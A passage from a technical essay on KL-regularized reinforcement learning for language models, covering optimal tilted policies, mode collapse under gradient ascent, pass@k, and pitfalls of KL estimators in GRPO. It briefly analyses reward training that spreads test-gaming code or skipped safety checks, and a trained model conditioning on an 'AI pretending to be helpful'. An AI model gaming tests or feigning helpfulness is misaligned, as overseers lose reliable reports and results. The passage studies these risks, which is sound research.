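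The marginal distribution of a variable that the reward ignores can change if that variable is correlated with one that the reward scores. In the Gaussian case, the ignored variable goes to extreme values because the reward pushes the scored variable to extremes. In the formality example, the drift stops at an ordinary value. This supports the distinction that *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* draws between unusual and plausible values of the scored variables. A pass mark that the reference model often reaches favors plausible values, while a score with no maximum, or a pass mark that the model almost never reaches, favors unusual ones.

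Many of the most worrying omitted variables help to earn the reward, as English does for a model that reasons better in it. If solutions with long working succeed 60 percent of the time and those with short working 20 percent, the tilted policy at β near zero triples the odds of long working. The same would apply to an agent that finishes more tasks by using more computing power or by skipping a safety check. The conditional guarantee is only that successful runs will skip the check as often as the reference model's successful runs did, which may be very often.

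### Rare answers and near ties

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) draw a less reassuring conclusion from the same formula. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Lowering β doesn't change this ratio, since the ratio doesn't contain β. Better exploration wouldn't help either, because the rarer answer is also rare under the optimal policy.

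When correct answers have equal reward, the optimal policy keeps whatever concentration of probability the reference model had among them. "KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse" seems to conflict with this result, partly because of how the paper defines "multimodal". It calls a policy multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability, and a reference model with a 15-to-1 preference between correct answers already fails that test.

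Under graded rewards, the optimum really does collapse. For any two responses,

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, and a gap of 0.0007 is enough to double them. Differences that a developer might regard as noise can therefore determine which behavior survives. Suppose a length penalty takes 0.01 off the reward of a long correct solution and nothing off a short one. At β = 0.001, the penalty multiplies the odds in favor of the short solution by about 22,000. At β = 0.1, it raises them by about 10 percent. A nearly neutral feature stays close to its odds under the reference model only if the reward differences attached to it are much smaller than β.

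Setting the ratio of the two responses' probabilities to 1 gives the β at which the policy switches from favoring one response to favoring the other. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model produces a response with reward 0.75 about 6.7 times as often as one with reward 1. The lower-reward response is still more likely under the optimal policy when β is above 0.132, and the higher-reward response is more likely when β is below it. If the rewards are equal, the response that is more likely under the reference model remains more likely at every β.

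### Which objectives keep the ratio

Some changes to the objective leave the ratio between tied responses alone. One is pass@k training, which rewards a policy for the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Developers use it against sharpening, where training concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show that the optimum has the same form as before, with β replaced by

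β_eff = β / [k(1 − p*)^(k−1)]

where p* is the optimal policy's own accuracy on the prompt. The effective penalty is therefore stronger on easy prompts and weaker on hard ones. With k = 4 and β = 0.5, optimal accuracy on the formality example is 52 percent, compared with 76 percent under the ordinary objective. On a prompt that the reference model gets right once in a thousand attempts, it is 14 percent instead of 0.7 percent.

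Correct answers keep their reference proportions under pass@4 too, so 80 percent of them are still formal. This follows from the chain rule, because pass@k depends only on how often the policy is correct. At the optimum, pass@k therefore spreads success across more prompts but doesn't favor unusual solutions to any one prompt. The related max@k objective, which uses the best reward among k attempts, also keeps the ratio between responses with equal reward.

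GX-Chen and colleagues show that penalizing the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), preserves the ratio too. The optimal policy is then β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The factor multiplying π_ref(y) is no longer exponential in the reward, but it is still the same for responses with equal reward.

An entropy bonus changes the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses. If the objective adds η times the policy's entropy to the usual terms, the optimum raises each reference probability to the power β/(β + η), which flattens the distribution. With η equal to β, a ratio of 15 to 1 becomes √15 to 1, or about 3.9 to 1. The flattening applies to bad responses as well as good ones.

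Self-distillation can push the ratio the other way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) analyzes a version in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has been shown a sampled correct answer. The average increase in a response's log-probability from such a demonstration replaces the reward in the tilt. Common answers appear as demonstrations more often, so their average increase tends to be larger.

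One can also change the ratio on purpose. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of a good but rare response by β log(p_common/p_rare), where p_common and p_rare are the reference model's probabilities for a chosen common response and the rare one. At the optimum, all responses above a quality threshold then have equal probability. In their experiments with language models, this change produced more varied valid answers. At β = 0.001, equalizing a 15-to-1 ratio takes a bonus of only 0.0027.

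| Objective | Odds between two correct answers that start at 15 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Reward with reverse or forward KL penalty | 15 to 1 |
| Pass@k with KL penalty | 15 to 1 |
| KL penalty plus an entropy bonus of equal weight | 3.9 to 1 |
| Reward bonus for rare correct answers | 1 to 1 |
| Self-distillation with KL penalty at β = 1 | about 20 to 1 |

The last row assumes that each demonstration doubles the odds of the answer it shows, and that answers appear in the demonstrations in proportion to their probability under the reference model.

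### Inherited flaws

Among equally rewarded responses, the policy inherits the reference model's flaws as well as its strengths. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this inheritance as a persisting bias. Suppose 30 percent of a model's solutions are correct, and 10 percent of the correct solutions and 60 percent of the incorrect ones contain a false step. Then 45 percent of all solutions contain a false step before training. Rewarding correct final answers can reduce this to 10 percent at the optimum, but no further, because correct solutions receive the same reward whether or not they contain a false step. If a flaw, such as writing code to suit the tests, is more common in responses that pass than in those that fail, training makes it more common overall.

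Korbak and colleagues discuss a filter that removes every response containing a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. They offer it as a way to change one behavior without damaging the rest, but it also preserves whatever it misses. If 20 percent of responses contain curses, removing them multiplies the share of everything else by 1.25, so politely worded insults would go from 4 percent of responses to 5 percent.

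### Training as conditioning

If the tilted policy is the reference model updated on evidence, then a trained model may still be a predictor of text, now predicting under the assumption that the text meets some standard. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Interactions with other approaches*, call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Their alternative is that training produces something else, such as an agent with its own goals. The post is part of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which looks for safe ways to use models that only predict, so it matters a great deal which assumption the model is predicting under.

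Some rewards are easy to interpret as conditionals. If the reward is 1 when a cat appears in a camera frame and 0 otherwise, maximizing it amounts to conditioning on a cat being in the frame. A reward for images that people find beautiful is harder to interpret. The model might condition on the world being more beautiful than usual, on this rater's taste, or on the images coming from someone who wants the rater's approval. A reward for helpfulness likewise fits both "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues conclude that even if training always produces some conditional, developers may not know which one.

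We can answer part of this objection with the closed form. Suppose the reference model's text is a mixture of two simulated authors, one sincere and one pretending, in a ratio of 99 to 1. If both kinds of text have the same distribution of rewards, the marginal formula shows that the optimal policy keeps the 99 to 1 ratio. Each explanation of the reward therefore keeps its prior weight, and the optimum doesn't pick one. If pretenders score slightly higher on average, a small β can greatly increase their share, as with any other near tie.

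But this holds only at the exact optimum and on the training prompts. A network that has settled on one author could produce the same text on those prompts as a network that has settled on the other, and different text elsewhere. The formula does not constrain the policy on prompts absent from training, where the objection is strongest.

To make the conditional easier to identify, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely a response is to have some property, then using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, the tilted policy is then exactly the reference model conditioned on a yes from a judge who says yes with that probability. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is the probability to the tenth power, which is equivalent to conditioning on ten independent judges all saying yes. A response rated 90 percent likely to have the property then gets a multiplier only about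 a third as large as one rated certain to have it. β therefore changes what the policy is conditioned on as well as the size of the update.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a related hypothesis in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. This refinement can teach the Assistant things that no character in the pretraining data knew, such as the syntax for a company's software tools. The closed form is more restrictive because it only reweights probabilities that the reference model already assigns.

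Whether mode collapse is evidence against the conditioning hypothesis depends on the reward. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a departure from the Bayesian limit, but with a graded reward and a small β, the limit is itself collapsed, so a collapsed model may be an accurate copy of it. Collapse is more informative under a pass/fail reward with a KL penalty. If the model then settles on one of several tied answers, it has moved away from the limit, and the training process must be the cause.

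## What gradient ascent does among equally rewarded outputs

The tilted policy is the exact optimum, and it keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs. Training approaches this optimum in many small steps, which may not preserve that ratio. Ordinary gradient ascent on reward alone favors whichever of two equally rewarded outputs is already more likely. In the simplest model of training, it eventually puts all the probability on one of them.

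That model is a softmax policy with one adjustable number, or logit, θ_i for each possible output i:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_k exp(θ_k)

A language model's last layer turns logits into next-token probabilities with the same formula. We set aside step size and random sampling for now by letting the logits move continuously along the exact gradient. This is softmax gradient flow, and its time t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps.

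### The ratio equation

The average reward is J = Σ_k p_k r_k. A small increase in θ_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂θ_i = p_i (r_i − J) = p_i a_i

where a_i is the output's reward minus the average reward. The logarithm of p_i/p_j is θ_i − θ_j, so under gradient flow

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

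If the two outputs have equal rewards, a_i and a_j both equal a, and the right side becomes a(p_i − p_j). When their reward is above average, a is positive, so the likelier output becomes even more likely relative to the other. This happens because the policy samples the likelier output more often and so reinforces it more often.

The effect reverses when the two outputs' reward is below the average, and the ratio of the likelier output's probability to the other's moves toward 1. With a pass/fail reward, correct answers are always above the average and wrong ones below it, so the flow concentrates probability on the likelier correct answers and evens out the probabilities of the wrong ones.

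In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the ratio equation and attribute mode collapse to it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that when two outputs tie for the highest reward, the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing for as long as the flow runs, unless they start out equally likely.

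### Natural policy gradient keeps the ratio

The factor p_i in the gradient comes from measuring step size by the change in the logits. Natural policy gradient measures it by the change in the distribution instead. For a small change dθ in the logits, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is half the variance of dθ_i under p, and the gain in reward is the covariance of a_i and dθ_i. The largest gain for a given divergence comes from setting dθ_i proportional to a_i, without the factor p_i. The ratio equation becomes

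d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = r_i − r_j

which is zero for equal rewards. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that this is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory.

If natural policy gradient on reward alone starts at the reference model, then p_i(t) is proportional to π_ref(i) exp(r_i t), which is the tilted policy with β = 1/t. Training therefore passes through every tilted policy in turn, from strong KL penalties to weak ones. Stopping at t = 10 gives the exact optimum for β = 0.1, and running forever under a pass/fail reward gives the filtered model.

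The exact natural gradient raises the logits of all correct outputs by the same amount, including those the model has not sampled. An unbiased estimate from samples has to divide each sampled output's update by that output's probability. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be sampled about once every thousand draws on average, and its update would then be a thousand times the normal size.

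### A worked trajectory

Suppose the prompt is "Name a city in France", and the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.3, "Lyon" with 0.2 and "Geneva" with 0.5. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The filtered model's probabilities for these answers are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

Barzdukas and colleagues solve this kind of flow by tracking u_i = exp(−θ_i) in place of the logits. We can choose the starting logits so that each u_i starts at 1/p_i. The chain rule then gives

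du_i/dt = −a_i / Σ_k exp(θ_k)

The output's own probability no longer appears in the equation, so the u values of equally rewarded outputs change at the same rate and stay the same distance apart. Here u starts at 3.33 for Paris and 5 for Lyon, so Lyon's u is always 1.67 higher.

The gradients p_i a_i add up to zero, so the sum of the logits stays constant, and so does the product of the u values, which is 3.33 × 5 × 2 = 33.3. Together with the earlier constants, this product determines the whole path. For example, when Paris's u has fallen to 1, Lyon's is 2.67 and Geneva's is 33.3/2.67 = 12.5. Their reciprocals are 1, 0.375 and 0.08, and dividing by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05.

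| Time | Paris | Lyon | Geneva | Odds of Paris to Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 1.5 |
| 8.6 | 0.623 | 0.277 | 0.100 | 2.2 |
| 14.6 | 0.687 | 0.258 | 0.055 | 2.7 |
| 66 | 0.819 | 0.171 | 0.010 | 4.8 |
| 1,090 | 0.946 | 0.054 | 0.0005 | 17.7 |
| Limit of the flow | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Filtered model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.5 |

Lyon is correct throughout, yet its probability rises to 28 percent and then falls toward zero.

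Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the wrong outputs vanish, but leave open how the flow finally divides probability among the correct ones. The correct output that started out most likely ends up with all of it, and if several tie exactly for most likely, they share it equally. This follows from the constant sum of the logits, which keeps the product of all the u values constant. As the wrong outputs vanish, their u values grow without limit, so at least one correct output's u must fall to zero. The differences among the correct outputs' u values are fixed, so only the smallest can reach zero, and it belongs to the correct output that started out most likely.

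The collapse is slow, though. At late times in this example, the share of wrong answers is about 1/(2t), while the odds of Paris to Lyon grow only as the square root of t, so t must quadruple for the odds to double.

Diversity falls much faster on hard prompts. Suppose the model starts with 0.6 percent on Paris, 0.4 percent on Lyon and 99 percent on Geneva, so the odds of Paris over Lyon are still 1.5 to 1. By the time it is 90 percent accurate, those odds are 12 to 1, compared with 2.2 to 1 in the original example. The result also depends on how the wrong answers divide their probability. If a great many of them share the 50 percent that Geneva had in the original example, their individual logits hardly move, so the correct logits have to rise further. The odds at 90 percent accuracy are then 7.6 to 1.

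### Which choices this describes

Gradient flow favors the most likely single output, which may not have the most likely feature. Suppose that, among correct responses, 100 formal wordings have 80 percent of the probability, at 0.8 percent each, and one informal sentence has the other 20 percent. If the policy has a separate logit for each whole response, the flow converges to the informal sentence, and the policy stops producing formal responses.

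A real model chooses token by token, which changes how the drift begins. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient for a policy with separate logits at every point in a sequence. The gradient for a token's logit is proportional to the probability of reaching that point, times the probability of choosing the token there, times how much better the token is than the average choice there.

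Suppose a model's first token commits it to English 60 percent of the time and French 40 percent, and half of its solutions in each language are correct. Neither language has an advantage, so their odds don't change at first. But the model samples more English solutions during training, so it improves faster in English. English solutions then get more reward on average, and training starts to favor them.

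Barzdukas and colleagues study a third case, in which the model is a mixture of fixed policies and training adjusts only the mixture weights. The ratio equation then holds for these weights, with each policy's average reward in place of r_i. They also trained small language models to behave like such mixtures, and reinforcement learning selected among the policies as expected.

These models lack the shared parameters of a real network, where updating the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Learning from long responses depends on this sharing, because a model may never sample the same thousand-token solution twice and would learn almost nothing if each response had its own logit. The ratio equation is therefore most useful for choices that recur in many samples, such as the final answer, the language or the general method.

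### The theorem about the nearest correct policy

Theorem 5.2 of *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) states that policy gradient on a pass/fail reward converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting point, among those the model can represent. The theorem assumes a convex family of policies and "suitable regularity conditions". Its conclusion conflicts with the worked trajectory, where gradient flow goes to Paris alone, at 1.20 nats, although the nearest always-correct policy is the filtered model, at 0.69 nats.

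The proof in their appendix is about a different procedure, which alternates between two steps:

1. Filter the current policy, keeping only its correct outputs in their current proportions.
2. Fit the policy to that filtered distribution as closely as the family allows.

With one logit per output, the first round of this procedure already lands on the filtered model, and later rounds leave it there.

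Shenfeld and colleagues show that a policy-gradient step points in the same direction as a gradient step on the procedure's fitting problem. This is correct, but one gradient step does not complete the fit. After that step, Paris is slightly more likely relative to Lyon than before, and the next round filters this changed policy, so the target drifts toward Paris.

Their appendix allows incomplete fits, provided that the fitting errors over all rounds have a finite sum. Gradient ascent on a softmax policy fails this condition. The error in each round is at least −log(accuracy), which is roughly the share of wrong answers once accuracy is high. In the example that share falls as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite. Mei and colleagues prove more generally that the shortfall in reward under exact softmax policy gradient cannot shrink faster than 1/t.

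The convexity assumption is less of a problem for the simplest softmax policies, which have a free logit for every output, because the average of two such policies is another one. But Shenfeld and colleagues give exponential families as an example of convex families, and most exponential families aren't convex. For example, the distributions of two independent coin flips form an exponential family, but no pair of independent coins can produce an equal mixture of "always two heads" and "always two tails".

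The appendix instead requires that a weighted geometric average of two policies, rescaled to sum to 1, stay in the family. Exponential families do meet this condition. The appendix also assumes that every policy in the family gives every output some probability, and that at least one is always correct. These two assumptions can both hold only if there are no wrong outputs. Including the limits of softmax policies would remove this conflict, but the proof's procedure would still not be gradient ascent. Shenfeld and colleagues concede that neural networks do not generally satisfy the geometric condition either.

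The theorem describes reasonably well what happens when a developer samples from a model, keeps the correct responses, trains on them until the fit is complete, and repeats. Natural policy gradient reaches the same limit when every output has its own logit.

Early in training, ordinary policy gradient also stays close to the nearest policy, meaning the one with the same accuracy and the smallest KL from the reference model. In the worked example, it is only 0.03 nats further from the reference model than the nearest policy at 94.5 percent accuracy, 0.12 nats further at 99 percent, and 0.51 nats further in the limit. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved models less in KL than fine-tuning on outside examples did, and this result could therefore hold even if the theorem were false.

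### Adding a KL penalty

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable. They write that neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus alters their ratio equation "as long as the objective remains expected return". Their proof covers reward alone, and a KL penalty changes the equation. The reward r_i is replaced by

r_i − β log [p_i / π_ref(i)]

and a_i by this quantity minus its average. At the tilted policy, the quantity equals β log Z for every output. Every a_i is then zero, and the flow stops at a policy that keeps the reference ratio.

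The flow also converges to the KL-regularized optimum from any starting point that gives every output some probability. Mei and colleagues prove that exact softmax policy gradient with an entropy bonus converges exponentially fast to its optimum. Their result applies here too, because the KL penalty expands into an entropy bonus of weight β plus a term β log π_ref(i) added to each output's reward. The claim that collapse persists under KL regularization is therefore wrong for a policy with one logit per output and exact gradients.

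Later in the paper, Sinha and colleagues make the weaker claim that KL regularization opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. This is much easier to defend, because a small penalty acts slowly. At the point on the worked trajectory where accuracy is 99 percent and the odds of Paris to Lyon are 4.8, a β of 0.001 means that the reward raises the odds 18 times as fast as the penalty lowers them. With β = 0.1, the penalty's effect is more than five times the reward's.

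The time to return to the optimum is also proportional to 1/β. Once the policy is close, its remaining error in the log-odds halves about every 1.4/β units of time, which is 14 units at β = 0.1 and 1,400 at β = 0.001. Training on reward alone takes 15 units to reach 94.5 percent accuracy. A run with a weak penalty can therefore become accurate, lose much of its diversity, and end long before the penalty restores that diversity.

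Exact gradient flow has no "point of no return" of the kind Sinha and colleagues describe, after which the output with the largest p_i a_i takes over for good, whatever the other rewards are. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The output worth 0.9 starts with the larger product, 0.038 against 0.009 for the output worth 1, and solving the flow shows that its probability climbs past 99 percent. But once the average reward exceeds 0.9, that output's advantage turns negative, and the output worth 1 overtakes it at a time of about 3,000. If training stopped at 1,000, the policy would appear to have collapsed permanently.

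According to the same paper's abstract, the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in rewards. That is the equation for natural policy gradient, under which the log-ratio of equally rewarded outputs stays constant.

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. Outcome i's logit then changes at the rate r_i − p_i R, where R is the sum of all possible outcomes' rewards, and the policy settles at probabilities proportional to reward, which are (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the example. This prevents collapse but also discards the reference model's preference for Paris.

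Two of their experiments bear on whether collapse happens in practice despite regularization. Both used GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that scores each sampled response against others sampled for the same prompt. In one, a small grid had 35 paths to one goal and 7 to another, all with equal rewards. GRPO with an entropy bonus learned to choose the first goal nearly 100 percent of the time. If the bonus applied to whole paths, the optimal policy would make all 42 equally likely and reach that goal 83 percent of the time, so the trained policy seems to have favored it much more than the optimal policy would.

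They also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, this time with a KL penalty toward the original model, on puzzles with many valid answers, such as reconstructing a stack of blocks from a view of its top. GRPO's samples covered 32 percent of the valid block structures, and inverse probability scaling raised this to 90 percent. In two other kinds of puzzle, coverage rose from 16 to 44 percent and from 10 to 61 percent. The comparison leaves out the original model, so it doesn't show how much of the missing diversity was lost in training and how much was never there.

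### Sampling noise and stopping early

Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, which breaks exact ties. Suppose Paris and Lyon both start at 25 percent, so the exact flow would keep them equal. In a group of eight samples, they appear equally often only about 20 percent of the time. Otherwise one of them, by chance, gets a larger update, and the flow then tends to widen the gap.

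Sampling noise especially disadvantages rare answers. In its simplest form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and leaves the logits of unsampled outputs unchanged. A correct answer with a probability of 0.001 is missing from 99.2 percent of groups of eight. In those groups its logit doesn't change, while the logits of any sampled correct answers rise if the group also contains a wrong answer. Averaged over many groups, these updates reproduce the ratio equation apart from a constant factor, but a single run can depart from the average in either direction, and a rare answer can survive if it happens to be sampled early.

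Subtracting the average reward also slows the collapse once a model is accurate. If all eight samples in a group are correct, each has the average reward, so the group doesn't change the model. At 99 percent accuracy, this happens in 92 percent of groups. Without the subtraction, each correct sample would raise its own logit even if the model never made a mistake, and the proportions of the correct answers would keep drifting at random.

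Stopping early preserves more of the reference model's proportions, because most of the change in the worked trajectory comes after the model is accurate. Going from 50 to 90 percent accuracy raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.2, while going from 90 to 99.95 percent raises them to 17.7. But under ordinary gradient ascent, stopping early is not a substitute for the KL penalty, because on the hard version of the prompt, stopping at 90 percent accuracy still leaves odds of 12 to 1.

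### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

So far every output has had its own logit, which let the policy match any distribution. Dymetman tests a policy that can't match every distribution, on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the reference model produces a valid one 35 percent of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the third.

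Dymetman trained this policy on the KL-penalized objective with exact gradients, so sampling noise played no part.

| β | Share of 000 | Other common sequences | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | spread over about 19 sequences | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 111 (20%), 222 (14%) | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | almost none | 0.04 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives about 49 percent of its probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. With a weak penalty, the trained policy's total variation distance from the filtered model is about 0.67, although another bigram policy is within 0.37 of it. The pattern was the same for eight randomly generated reference models.

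A bigram policy that stays close to the filtered model loses accuracy. The one with the smallest forward KL from the filtered model produces valid outputs only 39 percent of the time, barely more often than the reference model.

The limited policy class, to which Dymetman attributes the collapse, explains only part of it. A bigram policy that is always valid must follow each middle token with one fixed last token, so each middle token can appear in only one valid sequence, and the policy can use at most three of the nine. But it could keep 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions by copying the previous token each time. That policy is just as valid as one that always writes 000, and its KL divergence from the reference model is smaller, so it scores higher on the penalized objective at every β. The limited class therefore accounts for the loss of six sequences, and the path of gradient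 ascent accounts for the loss of two more.

Another of Dymetman's tests supports this division. He removed the bigram restriction so that the policy could represent the optimum, but exact gradient training from the reference model still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. A developer can likewise start with a strong penalty and weaken it gradually, which keeps the policy near the tilted policy for each β.

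Transformers can condition on every earlier token, so they are far less restricted than a bigram model. They may still be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, because it adjusts each token's probability according to the chance that the finished response will be correct. Dymetman cites proofs that for some reference models and simple checkers, no standard autoregressive model can match the filtered distribution. Memorizing one correct response is much easier, since the model only has to learn which token comes next.

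## How the penalty is computed, weakened or dropped

The KL divergence in the training objective is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute. Training code instead estimates the divergence from sampled responses and uses the estimate to update the parameters. Several common ways of doing this follow the gradient of an objective other than the intended one, and some recipes omit the penalty.

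### Two estimators

For a sampled response y, let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). The two usual estimators are

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

KL divergence is defined as the average of K1 over the policy's distribution. K3 adds ρ − 1, which averages to zero over the same distribution because Σ π(y)ρ(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1, so K3 also averages to the KL divergence. K3 is never negative, and it varies less between samples than K1 when the policy is close to the reference model. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used K1 to train InstructGPT, and DeepSeek used K3 for DeepSeekMath.

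In the two-response example from the first section, the reference model gives A and B 50 percent each, and the policy gives them 90 and 10 percent. K1 is 0.588 for A and −1.609 for B, while K3 is 0.143 for A and 2.391 for B. Both average 0.368 nats when weighted by the policy's probabilities.

### In the reward or in the loss

A program can subtract β times the estimate from the response's reward, treating the estimate as a fixed number. It can instead add the estimate to the loss, the function that training minimizes, and differentiate it directly. Standard GRPO adds it to the loss, as Lambert notes.

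Changing the policy changes how often it samples each response, and it also changes the estimate for each response. The gradient of an estimator k therefore has two terms:

∇E[k] = E[k ∇log π] + E[∇k]

Putting the estimate in the reward gives only the first term, and putting it in the loss gives only the second. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out the consequences for each estimator.

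For K1, the second term is the average of ∇log π(y), which is Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0. In the example, a small increase in A's logit raises log π(A) at a rate of 0.1 and lowers log π(B) at a rate of 0.9. These changes cancel when weighted by the probabilities of A and B, 0.9 and 0.1. K1 in the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient but no penalty, whatever the value of β. The first term is then the whole gradient, so K1 in the reward is correct.

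For K3, the second term is −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). So GRPO's penalty does pull the policy toward the reference model, but it minimizes a different divergence from the intended one. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the ρ − 1 that K3 includes to reduce noise. Doubling ρ − 1 would double the strength of the penalty without changing the estimate's average.

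Putting K3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. In the example, the effective penalty is 0.368 − 0.511 = −0.143, which is a bonus for moving away from the reference model. The bonus grows without limit as the policy's probability of any one response that the reference model produces approaches zero, so this objective has no maximum.

One repair is to put K3 in both places. Another is to use the squared estimator K2 = ½(log ρ)², which is biased as an estimate of the divergence but has the correct gradient in the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, instead multiplies K3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the samples. Differentiating this product gives both terms, and when π = π_old they add up to −log ρ ∇log π, the same as K1 in the reward. If the reference model gives a token 1,000 times the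 probability that the policy does, the uncorrected K3 loss multiplies that token's update by about 1,000, and the corrected loss multiplies it by 6.9. DeepSeek found that the oversized updates made training unstable.

### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

With a forward-KL penalty, the objective is Σ π(y)r(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y), plus a constant. At the maximum, the derivative must be the same for every response, or moving probability from one to another would improve the score. Call this common value Λ:

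r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ

Solving for the policy gives the optimum quoted earlier from GX-Chen and colleagues:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is always larger than the highest reward. The odds of response 1 over response 2 are their reference odds times (Λ − r₂)/(Λ − r₁), so two responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos with K3 in the loss, training converged to this optimum, not the tilted policy.

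Suppose β is 0.001 and two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, are equally likely under the reference model. The forward-KL optimum favors the better one by about 200 to 1, while the tilted policy favors it by more than 10⁴³ to 1. If the reward gap is only 0.01, the odds are 20 to 1 under the forward-KL optimum and 22,000 to 1 under the tilted policy. Features that barely affect the reward therefore stay much closer to their reference frequencies under the forward KL.

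The forward KL also does not directly penalize responses that the reference model never produces. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy may produce such a response if it has a higher reward than anything the reference model can write.

GRPO also usually divides each response's advantage, meaning its reward minus the group average, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that for large groups this is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation. At 99 percent accuracy on a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the penalty is about a tenth as strong as it would be without the division. The division doesn't affect the odds between equally rewarded responses.

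The table applies these formulas to a pass/fail reward at β = 0.1.

| Reference accuracy | Tilted policy | Forward-KL optimum | Forward KL with GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 99.99% | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 91.1% | 99.2% |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 99.0% |

The same β thus means something different in each implementation. Vojnovic and Yun note that dropping the division and multiplying K3 by π/π_old would restore the usual RLHF objective. DeepSeek-V3.2's recipe makes both changes.

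### Penalties on single tokens

Those results treat a whole response as one choice. Implementations usually compute the penalty token by token, and Tang and Munos point out that putting these token penalties in the loss leaves out the effect of early tokens on later penalties. This can break the guarantee that responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

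Suppose a model starts its solutions in English or French equally often, and 50 percent of the English solutions and 30 percent of the French ones are correct. The odds of English to French among correct solutions are then 5 to 3, and the tilted policy keeps those odds. If the loss instead includes a token-level reverse KL with β = 0.1, and we treat everything after the first token as a single choice, training makes both languages more than 99.9 percent accurate. The two opening tokens then lead to almost the same reward and stay equally likely, so the odds among correct solutions become 1 to 1. With K3 in the loss instead, they become about 5 to 4.

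The odds change because the French solutions need a larger correction later. A penalty on the full response counts that correction against the French opening, but a token-level loss doesn't. Putting K1 in the reward avoids the problem if each token's update includes the penalties on all later tokens. Even with a token-level loss, the policy keeps the reference model's odds between two possible tokens at any single point where both lead to the same expected reward.

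### The four configurations in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition math problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. Each update used fresh samples from the current policy.

| Configuration | Average effect on a single choice | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
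| K1 in reward | Reverse-KL penalty, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in loss | No penalty, only noise | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in reward | Reverse-KL penalty minus a forward-KL penalty | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in loss | Forward-KL penalty | Stable |

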